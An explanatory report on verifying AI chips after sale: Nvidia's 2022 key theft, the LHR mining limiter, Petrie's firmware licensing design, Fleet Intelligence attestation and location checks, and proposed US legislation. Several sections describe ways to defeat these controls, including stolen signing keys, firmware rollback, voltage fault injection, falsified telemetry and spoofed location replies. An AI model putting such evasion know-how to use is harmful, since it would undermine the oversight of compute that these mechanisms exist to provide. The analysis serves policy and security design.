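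Lapsus$ threatened to publish a 250-gigabyte hardware folder that it said contained chip designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. SemiAnalysis called the prospect a national security disaster, mainly because Chinese companies could copy the designs. SemiAnalysis also warned that the leaked configuration files described products Nvidia would still be selling well into 2024, so any weakness the files helped reveal could have stayed useful for years.

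Nvidia can repair a flaw by signing a corrected release and using rollback protection to block the old one, but this doesn't work if a firmware key is stolen, because the thief can sign new releases too.

Source code can also expose keys directly if programmers left them in the files. The anonymous commenter who found the signing application hoped that Nvidia "isn't just keeping the keys in the main repository". The commenter also noticed that the application's encryption used a fixed value where good practice calls for a new one each time, and thought this might be a security issue.

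### Lite Hash Rate, Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already used signed code to restrict what owners can do with its GPUs. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, it launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limit that halved the card's speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to deter miners so that more cards reached gamers. It later applied the limit, known as Lite Hash Rate (LHR), to its other gaming cards.

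Part of the limit was in the driver, which runs on the owner's computer. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, Nvidia said owners could not remove the limit, because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. Signature checks on the driver and the firmware were meant to stop anyone from substituting edited versions. The limiter also looked for other signs of mining, such as a card with no monitor attached.

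The RTX 3060's mining limit held for less than a month. In March 2021 Nvidia gave developers and Windows testers a driver, 470.05, that lacked the full limit. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the cards accepted it because it was a genuine, signed Nvidia driver. Nvidia withdrew the download, but copies were already circulating and the driver had no expiry date. Some of the other checks still worked, and the mistake affected only Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux.

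Nvidia's repair came too late for cards already sold, whose owners could keep using the faulty driver. From mid-May 2021, Nvidia shipped RTX 3060 cards that required a newer driver, according to *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021). Smith guessed that Nvidia had burned fuses in the new cards to block older firmware, which would in turn block older drivers. This rollback problem would be worse for governance firmware, which is meant for chips that owners already have.

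Lapsus$ then used the limiter in its 2022 extortion, offering to "forget about" the hardware folder if Nvidia issued a firmware update that removed the limit, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms Hackers Stole Intellectual Property As DLSS Source Code Leaks Online*. The group also claimed to have its own way around the limit. SemiAnalysis reports that the group first offered this workaround for $10, then raised the price to $1 million. According to ITPro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*, the group said it would not publish the tool for fear of disabling people's cards, but that a good developer could build one from the leaked code.

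These offers are weak evidence about the firmware keys. A group that could sign Nvidia firmware could have produced the update itself, so the group's demand suggests that it had no such key or did not know it had one. The group might also have made the demand for publicity.

Independent programmers were weakening the limit before the theft. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that a program called NBMiner had raised mining speeds to about 70% of the full rate. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that removed the limit altogether on most cards. Tom's Hardware measured more than 100 million hashes a second on an RTX 3080 Ti using the software, compared with the 85 to 88 million PC Gamer gives for that model before the unlock. The software did not work on the RTX 3050 or the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which used a newer version of the limiter,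 as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* confirmed for the 3080.

The unlock came about ten weeks after the leak, but the timing is weak evidence that the leaked files made it possible. Programmers had been making progress without those files, and according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, NiceHash did not reveal how it had done it.

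Nvidia apparently removed the mining limit itself. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported in October that a new official driver no longer limited mining, although the release notes did not mention the change. The report relied on one user's tests. By then Ethereum had stopped using mining, so the limit had lost most of its purpose.

Nobody is known to have used a stolen Nvidia firmware key. The mining limit failed first because Nvidia signed a driver by mistake in 2021 and then because of outside software, and Nvidia finally dropped it. Governance firmware could avoid some of these problems. The mining limiter had to recognize one kind of computation, and Petrie thinks offline licensing would probably be simpler because it only needs to count how much a chip has been used. Offline licensing could also run on the chip, whereas the limiter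 ran partly in a driver on the owner's computer. But a release signed by mistake would still pass the chip's checks, as the 2021 driver did.

### What the theft implies about firmware keys

One view is that the theft is weak evidence about whether the firmware keys were exposed. The leaked certificates had expired years earlier, and Nvidia no longer needed their keys for new releases, so copies could have sat in an archive on the corporate network that nobody thought to protect. The firmware keys were still in use and protected Nvidia's own products, including the mining limit it was trying to enforce. A company might well keep such keys in special hardware, away from ordinary staff accounts, while being careless with the keys to expired certificates.

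The opposing view is that the old keys show how Nvidia handled secrets when a leak would harm outsiders. Microsoft had made its exemption for old certificates public in 2015, and Nvidia could have destroyed the private keys once it had no further use for them. Instead, it kept them in a form that an intruder could copy, and Windows users faced the consequences. In a Venafi article, the company's Eddie Glenn compared the keys to "master keys to a kingdom that has locks that can never be changed". Venafi sells tools for managing such keys and so profits from this worry, but the comparison fits the Windows exemption well.

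The worry applies to governance firmware because Nvidia's interests may differ from a verifier's. Nvidia has strong commercial reasons to protect a key that guards its own designs, but it may care less about a licence check that its customers dislike and that exists to reassure a foreign government. Petrie notes that chip makers may want to build such a mechanism cheaply and with little disruption to customers, and he recommends independent audits and testing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the RAND think tank, lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of verification through features built into chips. It adds that insecure chips may need to be replaced.

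The theft shows that Nvidia had at least two private signing keys that could be copied, and that it had not destroyed them when they expired. It does not show that the firmware keys were stored the same way, and the lack of modified firmware since 2022 is evidence that the published files did not include the firmware keys. Still, the theft gives a verifier good reason to ask for evidence that Nvidia guards those keys well instead of assuming it.

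Nvidia probably has much of that evidence. The company knows where the two old private keys were stored and whether the firmware keys were in the same place. The theft would be strong evidence that the firmware keys were exposed if both sets were ordinary files on the same network, but weak evidence if Nvidia had generated the firmware keys inside hardware that never exports them. An outside auditor could check how the keys were stored and who can approve a signature.

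The auditor would also need the signing system's records from February 2022. Hardware that prevents an intruder from copying a key can still sign whatever an authorized account submits, and Lapsus$ specialized in taking over employees' accounts. A signature in those records that matched no official release would be a serious warning, even if the key had never left Nvidia.

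## How would governance firmware reach chips already sold, and whose keys would it depend on?

A chip already in a data centre can gain a governance feature without new hardware only if its vendor signs a firmware update and its owner installs it. The fullest public design for such an update seems to be Petrie's 2024 proposal for offline licensing. Under this proposal, a regulator would decide whether each chip could keep working, but the regulator's decisions would take effect only if the chip was running the right vendor-signed firmware.

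### How many chips a retrofit would have to reach

According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, the five biggest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the fourth quarter of 2025. Nvidia chips made up about half of that total but more than 66% of the computing capacity. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200 add up to about 3.6 million chips by the end of 2024.

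These totals count deliveries, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database does not subtract retired chips. The institute thinks this makes little difference, because sales have grown so fast that most chips are recent. That growth also means the 20 million figure is already out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year.

Chips stay useful for several years, though specialists disagree about how many. Epoch AI found that the typical leading chip was still training frontier models 3.9 years after its release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years for individual designs. Owners can keep using a chip for other work after that.

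New hardware features would take years to arrive. Petrie expected in 2024 that a more secure version of his design, with its own hardware, would take two to four years to reach new chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review by a computing researcher at the University of Chester, cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and adds a further four years for wide deployment.

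Suppose a new feature reached the market in three years and computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year. By then the world would have about 18 times today's capacity, all without the feature. Even if every chip sold from then on had it, the older chips would still supply 38% of capacity a year later and 15% a year after that. If growth slowed, their share would fall more slowly.

A small share of the chips already sold could still be enough to break an agreement. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100s' worth of computing power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives 100,000 H100s as an example of the scale that frontier developers use. On those figures, the chips sold by the start of 2026 could fill about 150 clusters of that size.

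### Petrie's design, step by step

A licence in Petrie's design is a small file containing a licence number, the identity of the chip it is for, and the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) that chip may run. The regulator signs the file with its private key, and the owner loads it onto the chip, which needs no internet connection. The owner of an isolated data centre could email the regulator a list of chip identity numbers and get the licences back the same way.

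The chip would then work as follows:

1. After secure boot, the firmware looks in the chip's permanent memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that its number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used, and that the allowance is sensible (not negative, for example). It also checks the regulator's signature, using a public key inside the firmware.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it needs one and refuses to compute.
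4. If a licence passes, the chip records its number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally.
5. The meter falls as the clock ticks. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The first check stops an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the second stops an owner from reusing it on the same chip. The second is harder to enforce because the chip has to keep a record of the licences it has used. If that record were in ordinary flash memory, the owner could copy the memory before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards, and the chip would accept the licence again. Petrie therefore suggests recording used licences in fuses, as chips do for rollback protection.

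Petrie chose to count clock cycles because all AI chips can do it and the count closely tracks how long a chip has been in use. The count does not indicate what work the chip was doing, but this design, unlike Nvidia's mining limiter, does not need to tell one kind of work from another. Chips probably have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagreed.

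A governance update does not work if the owner can reinstall older vendor-signed firmware that lacks the licence check. The owner would therefore have to install the new version and raise the chip's rollback counter. Factories could do both steps for new chips, but for chips already sold the regulator would depend on the owner to do them.

### Has anyone built it?

In 2024 Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version would take six months. In the best case, he thought, a firmware update could bring the design to new and existing chips within 12 months. He warned that the work was hard to estimate because chip makers do not publish the relevant details.

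More than two years later, there seems to be no public evidence that anyone has built such firmware. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 only that it "may be possible". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie co-wrote, lists as future work studying whether the processors inside existing chips are secure and capable enough to take on such tasks through a firmware update. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats offline licensing as a feature manufacturers would have to build into future hardware, probably because of a regulation or treaty.

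Ansari's review of proposals published between 2022 and 2026 classes on-chip metering as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. That category includes meters that need new circuits, so a firmware version may not be as hard to build. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts operations and data transfers, and that designers could adapt these counters. But he considers this the weakest option against a determined opponent, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and they are accessible through firmware.

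Some chip functions are already licensed commercially. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock certain features of a chip. A vendor has an obvious reason to build that, but less reason to build a scheme that can shut down its customers' hardware for a regulator. Outsiders can't easily develop such a scheme themselves, because a production chip with secure boot would reject their prototype firmware.

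### How long would a licence last?

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. He does not give a clock speed, but at 1.7 GHz (1.7 billion cycles a second) the licence would last about 6.8 days of continuous running.

If each used licence burns a fuse, the number of spare fuses limits how many licences a chip can ever accept. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare fuses, but the number on the H100 is not public. With 100 spare fuses, the chip would use up its last licence after 681 days.

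Larger licences would make the fuses last longer:

| Clock cycles per licence | Running time per licence at 1.7 GHz | Total running time with 100 spare bits | Total running time with 30 spare bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6.8 days | 1.9 years | 7 months |
| 2.7 × 10^15 | 18 days | 5 years | 18 months |
| 10^16 | 68 days | 19 years | 5.6 years |

The drawback is that the regulator would take longer to stop a chip. If it stopped issuing licences, an owner who had just started a 68-day licence could keep using the chip for the full 68 days, and longer with other licences in reserve. To limit stockpiling, Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

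Larger licences also don't help a chip that often loses power. In Petrie's design, powering down a chip erases whatever remains on the meter, so the chip needs a new licence when it restarts. An owner who powered down a chip once a week would use 260 licences in five years. With 100 spare bits, the chip would again run out of them in less than two years.

Petrie's alternative needs no spare fuses. Each time the chip starts, it would generate a request containing a random number, and the regulator would sign a permission for that request only, so an old permission would not match the new number. But the regulator would have to answer every time a chip restarted, and if its service failed, the chip would stay off.

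A firmware update can't add fuses to chips already sold, but a chip designed for licensing could have more of them. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a proposal for new chips, Petrie (2025) calculates that 2,000 one-time bits would be enough for daily licences over five years.

### Why the regulator's key would depend on the vendor's

Under Petrie's design, an owner who wanted unlimited use would have to get past the vendor's signature on the firmware and the regulator's signature on each licence. The second protection depends on the first, because the licence check exists only in firmware that the vendor has signed.

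Petrie suggests that several regulators might have to sign each licence, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. If any two of three regulators must sign, a thief who steals one regulator's private key cannot issue a licence.

A thief who had the vendor's firmware key instead could sign a version that contains three public keys of their own, or no licence check at all, and the chip would accept it. This would work even if all the regulators' private keys stayed secret, so requiring 20 signatures out of 30 would make no difference.

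O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the licence issuer's public key in memory that nobody can modify. This would stop someone from swapping the key, but firmware would still have to read it and check the licence against it, and replacement firmware could skip that check. Preventing this would require either building the check into the chip's circuits or dividing the vendor's power to sign firmware.

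Petrie writes that an attacker could steal the manufacturer's key, or get an employee to add a backdoor or produce a modified version. He proposes shared signing for the regulators but not for the manufacturer.

Petrie suggests that the vendor could also distribute licences from its existing servers, although he thinks a regulator should decide who gets them, because a vendor might avoid refusing a customer for fear of bad publicity. Distributing licences would not let the vendor forge them, but the vendor could delay them or fail to deliver them. Petrie also expects the vendor to keep a record of each chip's public key, which verifiers would need to check attestation reports.

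A retrofit covering most of the world's AI chips would need the cooperation of several vendors, some of which would also be under scrutiny. Google uses most of its AI chips in its own data centres, according to Epoch AI. If it signs the firmware for those chips, it would control the signing key for the firmware meant to restrain it. Similarly, in an agreement between the United States and China, American verifiers might have to trust Huawei's signature on Chinese chips, while Chinese verifiers would have to trust Nvidia's.

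Petrie and Aarne point out that several companies make the components on an AI accelerator board, so a retrofit might not need the main chip designer. For example, designers might reprogram a networking component through its own firmware. The verifier would then depend on the firmware key of that component's maker instead.

### Persuading owners to install the update

Petrie's first choice is a law that requires owners to update chips they have already bought. If that is not possible, he suggests requiring the update for owners who want to keep their warranty or to receive favourable treatment under US export rules when they buy more chips. Vendors might cooperate if the licence check let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude.

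Governments could reach most of the world's AI computing capacity by persuading a few companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. Vendors also have some influence over their customers after a sale. In November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software to check chip locations, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. However, TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

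These incentives are weakest for the people that export controls are meant to stop. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s' worth of computing power into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. Someone who bought smuggled chips probably has no warranty to lose and won't apply for approval to buy more. If they ignore the update, their chips will keep working, because the old firmware does not expire.

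A retrofit is therefore better suited to an agreement in which governments declare their chips and show that each one has the update. It would not disable chips that a government had hidden, although it could make declared chips harder to divert later. A stolen chip would stop working when its licences ran out, and an owner who had secretly sold some chips would have to keep requesting licences for them as if it still had them.

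Even law-abiding owners would have reasons to hesitate. A late licence could halt a training run. A raised rollback counter can't go back down, so an owner whose new firmware was unreliable would have to wait for the vendor to fix it. In the 2025 proposal, Petrie also considers an attacker who destroys every copy of the key that signs licences, which would disable the chips permanently. The same danger exists if the check is in firmware. A government might also object to giving foreign regulators a way to shut down its data centres. Petrie thinks owners would probably still prefer licences to giving regulators remote access to their chips.

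After the owner installs the update, the verifier needs an attestation report showing that the chip runs the new firmware and that the owner has raised the rollback counter. Without the raised counter, the owner could reload the old version the next day. Petrie was not sure whether existing reports include the counter's value, and hoped that vendors could add it if not. Nvidia's Ampere cards without the external security chip do not support firmware attestation, so their owners would need some other way to prove that they had complied.

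### Physical attacks

Petrie acknowledges that without new hardware, his design is vulnerable to people who tamper with the chip itself. They might interfere with the wires that carry the meter's readings, or disable the part of the mechanism that halts the chip.

Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on secure boot that uses fault injection instead of a stolen key. The attacker replaces the firmware, then briefly disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature, which can make the check pass on an unprotected chip. Nvidia says it has added defences against such attacks, but O'Gara and colleagues list it as an open question how well secure boot would protect licensing. They explain that chip security has mostly aimed to protect users from outsiders, whereas with licensing the user may be the attacker, with physical access to the chip and plenty of time.

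How much this matters depends on what an attacker is willing to risk. O'Gara and colleagues use three categories of opponent from earlier work: those who spend little and are very anxious not to be caught, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who don't care whether anyone notices. Petrie's firmware might be enough against the first group. Against the second, inspectors would need to be able to see signs of tampering, and Petrie recommends unannounced visits. Ansari thinks visible evidence of tampering is the right standard and compares it with international inspection of nuclear facilities.

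Making tampering visible would not stop the third group. Petrie and Aarne conclude that evidence of tampering is enough for checking what a chip has done, but that a credible promise about future use needs hardware that permanently disables the chip when someone tampers with it. Chips already in data centres generally have no enclosure that does this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes developing seals and camera systems for them, which could reveal tampering but not prevent it.

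In 2025 Petrie said the weakness of his firmware design was its reliance on single points of failure. His newer proposal would spread up to 10,000 small circuits across a chip. Each would check separately for a licence and block part of the chip's work if there was none. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip. They would occupy about 0.5% of an H100-sized chip, but vendors would have to design them in from the start.

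Petrie defends the firmware version by arguing that physical attacks may need expensive equipment and would be difficult to carry out reliably on thousands of chips. He considers it most important to prevent attacks that an opponent can repeat cheaply on that scale. Altered firmware would be such an attack if the opponent could sign it, because the same file could work on every chip that trusted the key.

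## What do today's checks on installed Nvidia chips rely on?

Nobody seems to have put governance firmware on chips already in data centres. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's free software for monitoring GPUs, is the nearest thing in use to vendor-backed verification of installed chips. On newer chips it also checks the firmware, and most of that check depends on Nvidia.

### How a monitoring tool became an export-control tool

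In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that helps data-centre operators spot overheating, errors and wasted capacity. It became generally available in May 2026. An operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent records the GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory use and errors, along with server details such as drivers and network traffic. The operator can view all its servers on one online dashboard.

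In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring some customers to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which get preferred access to its chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would also require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no timetable.

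Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI's estimates put that at roughly 1% of the AI chips the company had shipped by the end of 2025. The new requirement could raise the share, because access to chips is a strong incentive. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US company with a base in Malaysia, as saying his company would gladly promise to use the tool if that helped it get approval for sales there.

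### From the chip's key to a pass or fail

On Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, Fleet Intelligence checks the firmware once a day or whenever the operator asks. NVIDIA describes the process in its launch post:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and settings.
2. The GPU signs the measurements, using a certificate on the chip that leads back to Nvidia.
3. The agent sends the signed report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
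4. That service compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values and returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence.

The checks rely first on the chip's own signing key. If Nvidia destroys all other copies during manufacture, as Nertney says it does for the H100, only the chip can use the key afterwards. Anyone who kept a copy could sign a report that passes the checks while the chip runs something other than what the report states.

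The checks then rely on Nvidia's root certificate, which has no outside authority above it. Nvidia also runs the service that verifiers use to check whether it has revoked a certificate. Intel (2026), which offers its own attestation service, publishes a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs in which the certificates behind the chips' reports expire on 31 December 9999. They effectively never expire, so a verifier who wanted to stop trusting one would have to rely on Nvidia to revoke it or keep a separate list.

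Firmware passes the check if it matches reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the release and then signed. A match shows that the chip is running firmware Nvidia released, but not what that firmware does. If Nvidia wrote governance firmware, it would also decide which copies counted as genuine.

A pass might not be enough for a verifier. Suppose Nvidia published reference values for two releases, one with a licence check and an older one without it. Both could pass, since both would be authentic Nvidia firmware, so the verifier would also need to know which release the chip was running. Intel's sample includes the card's firmware version, so a verifier could check it, but someone who saw only "pass" on a dashboard could miss the difference.

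The last step, the comparison, is the easiest for someone other than Nvidia to do. By default, Intel's service checks only the Intel processor and forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia, although Intel describes the two companies' services as independent verifiers. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's returns an error. Intel also offers a local verifier, which compares the GPU's report with the reference values without calling Nvidia's attestation service. It still gets the reference values and the certificate status from Nvidia, so it protects a customer against an outage more than against a dishonest vendor.

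| Link | What a verifier learns from it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Device key | The report came from one particular chip | Nvidia alone during manufacture, then the chip |
| Root certificate and revocation service | Nvidia made the chip and still accepts its certificate | Nvidia alone |
| Reference values | The firmware matches an Nvidia release | Nvidia alone |
| Attestation service | The report passes or fails the comparison | Nvidia by default, but a local verifier can replace it |
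| Agent on the server | Nothing by itself, because it only collects and forwards the report | The chip's owner |

The owner's control of the agent barely weakens the firmware check, because the agent cannot forge the chip's signature. The temperature and usage figures are more vulnerable. Nvidia describes the chip signing its integrity measurements but doesn't describe it signing these figures, and because the agent is open source, an owner could probably alter it to send false ones. A customer looking for faulty hardware would have no reason to do this, but one trying to hide a training run might.

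### Why the H100 is missing

The firmware check covers only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* instructions state that Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper chips, such as the H100, without attestation. NVIDIA also lists two older designs, Ampere and Ada Lovelace, among those the agent accepts. Operators can monitor the health of these older chips, but Fleet Intelligence gives them no signed evidence of the chips' identity or firmware.

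This seems odd, because the H100 can sign such evidence. It does so in confidential-computing mode, and Intel lists it among the GPUs its own attestation service supports. Intel recommends combining the GPU's report with one from a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, because the GPU alone does not give complete protection. Fleet Intelligence does its firmware check only on systems where confidential computing is off, so the two checks cover different situations:

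| Chip | Confidential computing on | Confidential computing off |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | Signed report, through Nvidia's or Intel's attestation service | Fleet Intelligence monitors the chip but does not check its firmware |
| Blackwell | Signed report, through Nvidia's or Intel's attestation service | Signed report, through Fleet Intelligence |

The most likely reason for the gap is that the H100 produces these reports only when confidential computing is on, though the installation page doesn't explain it. In December 2025 the Turkish broadcaster TRT World reported that Nvidia was exploring ways to make the location feature it was developing work on Hopper and Ampere chips.

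On the millions of H100s and H200s already sold, an inspector could get proof that governance firmware was running only if the owner turned on confidential computing. After the test, the owner could restart the chip with other firmware, if its rollback counter still allowed that. The inspector would therefore need to repeat the test at times the owner could not predict, or require the owner to leave confidential computing on.

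### How well the tool can show where a chip is

TRT World also reported that the new software could estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia-run servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the general method, in which a server at a known location messages the chip and times its reply, which includes proof of the chip's identity.

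Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a message and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the message and reply together covered at most 3,000 kilometres. The chip is therefore within 1,500 kilometres of the server and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The method assumes that the reply came from the chip and not from a computer in Malaysia holding a copy of the chip's key.

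It is unclear whether Fleet Intelligence works this way today. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes location in terms of "compute zones", groups such as a data centre or a country, to which customers assign their machines. A newly enrolled machine appears as "Unassigned". The guide does not mention timing signals. A zone label records only where the customer has placed the machine on the dashboard, so it is weak evidence of location if the customer is lying. However, the Argentine news site Infobae reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not explained how it will verify locations during audits. Nvidia says it will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

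### Whether Nvidia receives the data

Press accounts disagree about whether Nvidia can see data from its Fleet Intelligence software. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as writing that the software "does not provide data directly to Nvidia". But Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia could see if its chips appeared in places where it is not allowed to sell them.

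According to Nvidia's documentation, the agent sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, which keeps them for 365 days by default, and the signed firmware reports go to Nvidia's attestation service. The code documentation on pkg.go.dev (2026), a site for software written in Go, describes part of the agent as exporting health data to a central point for "long-term storage". Nvidia also says it will gather anonymous fault data from all its customers to help predict failures. Customers can read the agent's source code or save a sample of its output to see what it collects.

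TechCrunch could still be right in a narrower sense, because the data may reach Nvidia's servers without its export-compliance staff examining it. Nvidia presents the tool as a way for customers to show auditors where their chips are, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. The user guide does not state which Nvidia employees can see a customer's records. A government that ran its data centres on Nvidia chips would probably care who could see them, because the records would show how many chips it had enrolled and how heavily each one was being used.

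TechCrunch also wrote that the tool cannot identify smuggled chips on its own, and the documentation supports this. An owner has to install the agent and enrol each server, and can uninstall the agent with one command. On 30 November the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped the servers with Blackwell chips that were reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia. If that customer had never enrolled them, Fleet Intelligence would have had no record of them. If it had, the servers might have stopped reporting, but servers also stop reporting when they break down or lose their connection.

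An auditor also cannot tell from a chip's location who is using it. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in another country without importing any, as TecnoAndroid points out. The Commerce Department issued rules on such remote access in November 2026, and Nvidia says it will apply them worldwide. To verify an agreement that limits AI training, an inspector would also need to know what the chips were computing. Fleet Intelligence reports how busy the chips are, but an inspector cannot tell from that whether they are training a new model or running an old one.

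### The dispute over compulsory tracking

The US Congress may soon make some form of chip tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* in early December 2026 that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

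According to Eastland, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. It gives the department a year to impose them, up from 180 days in the original bill. Audits alone could satisfy the law, so it might not require any cryptographic proof from the chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise visits, so smugglers could have time to move evidence.

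The committee's version applies to chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It therefore seems to leave out chips already abroad that stay with the same user, as well as chips inside the United States. Even if it becomes law, it would not be a general way of checking installed chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In July 2025, the association and other industry groups had asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it legislated.

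Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the Act, gives a different account of Nvidia's view. He told *MIT Technology Review* that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. One supporter's recollection is weak evidence, but other evidence also suggests it can be done. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of delay-based location on H100s. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers costing about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small next to Nvidia's revenue.

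By requiring Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia shows that it considers monitoring practical when the owner cooperates. The association's doubts matter more for a check that has to work even when the owner tries to defeat it, and designing such a check would also be the harder problem for an arms-control agreement.

### Backdoors, kill switches and who can turn a chip off

Nvidia can use Fleet Intelligence to monitor enrolled chips but not to disable them, even if one turns up in a forbidden country. Nvidia said when announcing the tool that it provides "read-only" data and cannot change how a GPU operates. Infobae notes that the Chip Security Act would not change this, because it concerns where chips are and not whether they run.

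In 2025, Nvidia said its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors and argued that both were bad ideas for GPUs. It has also said it does not install secret tracking devices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Transformer notes that measuring delays requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, and suggests that Nvidia's main worry is losing the trust of foreign customers.

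Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each chip would have to check its licence before connecting, according to Infobae. This resembles offline licensing and conflicts more directly with Nvidia's position. Refusing to renew a licence would eventually have the same effect as a kill switch, though supporters could argue that the two differ because nobody can send the chip a command to stop. If Nvidia considered the licence check a kill switch and refused to sign the firmware, the government would have to persuade or compel the company.

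China has objected even to location checks. Its top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether such features could give the United States backdoor access to secure systems, TRT World reports. Nvidia denies this. Chinese engineers could test part of the denial by reading the agent's source code, but they could not check the closed firmware this way. Operators in China who enrolled would also be sending records to an American company. Transformer adds that if buyers distrusted tracked chips, some might choose Huawei's instead, which US controls would not cover.

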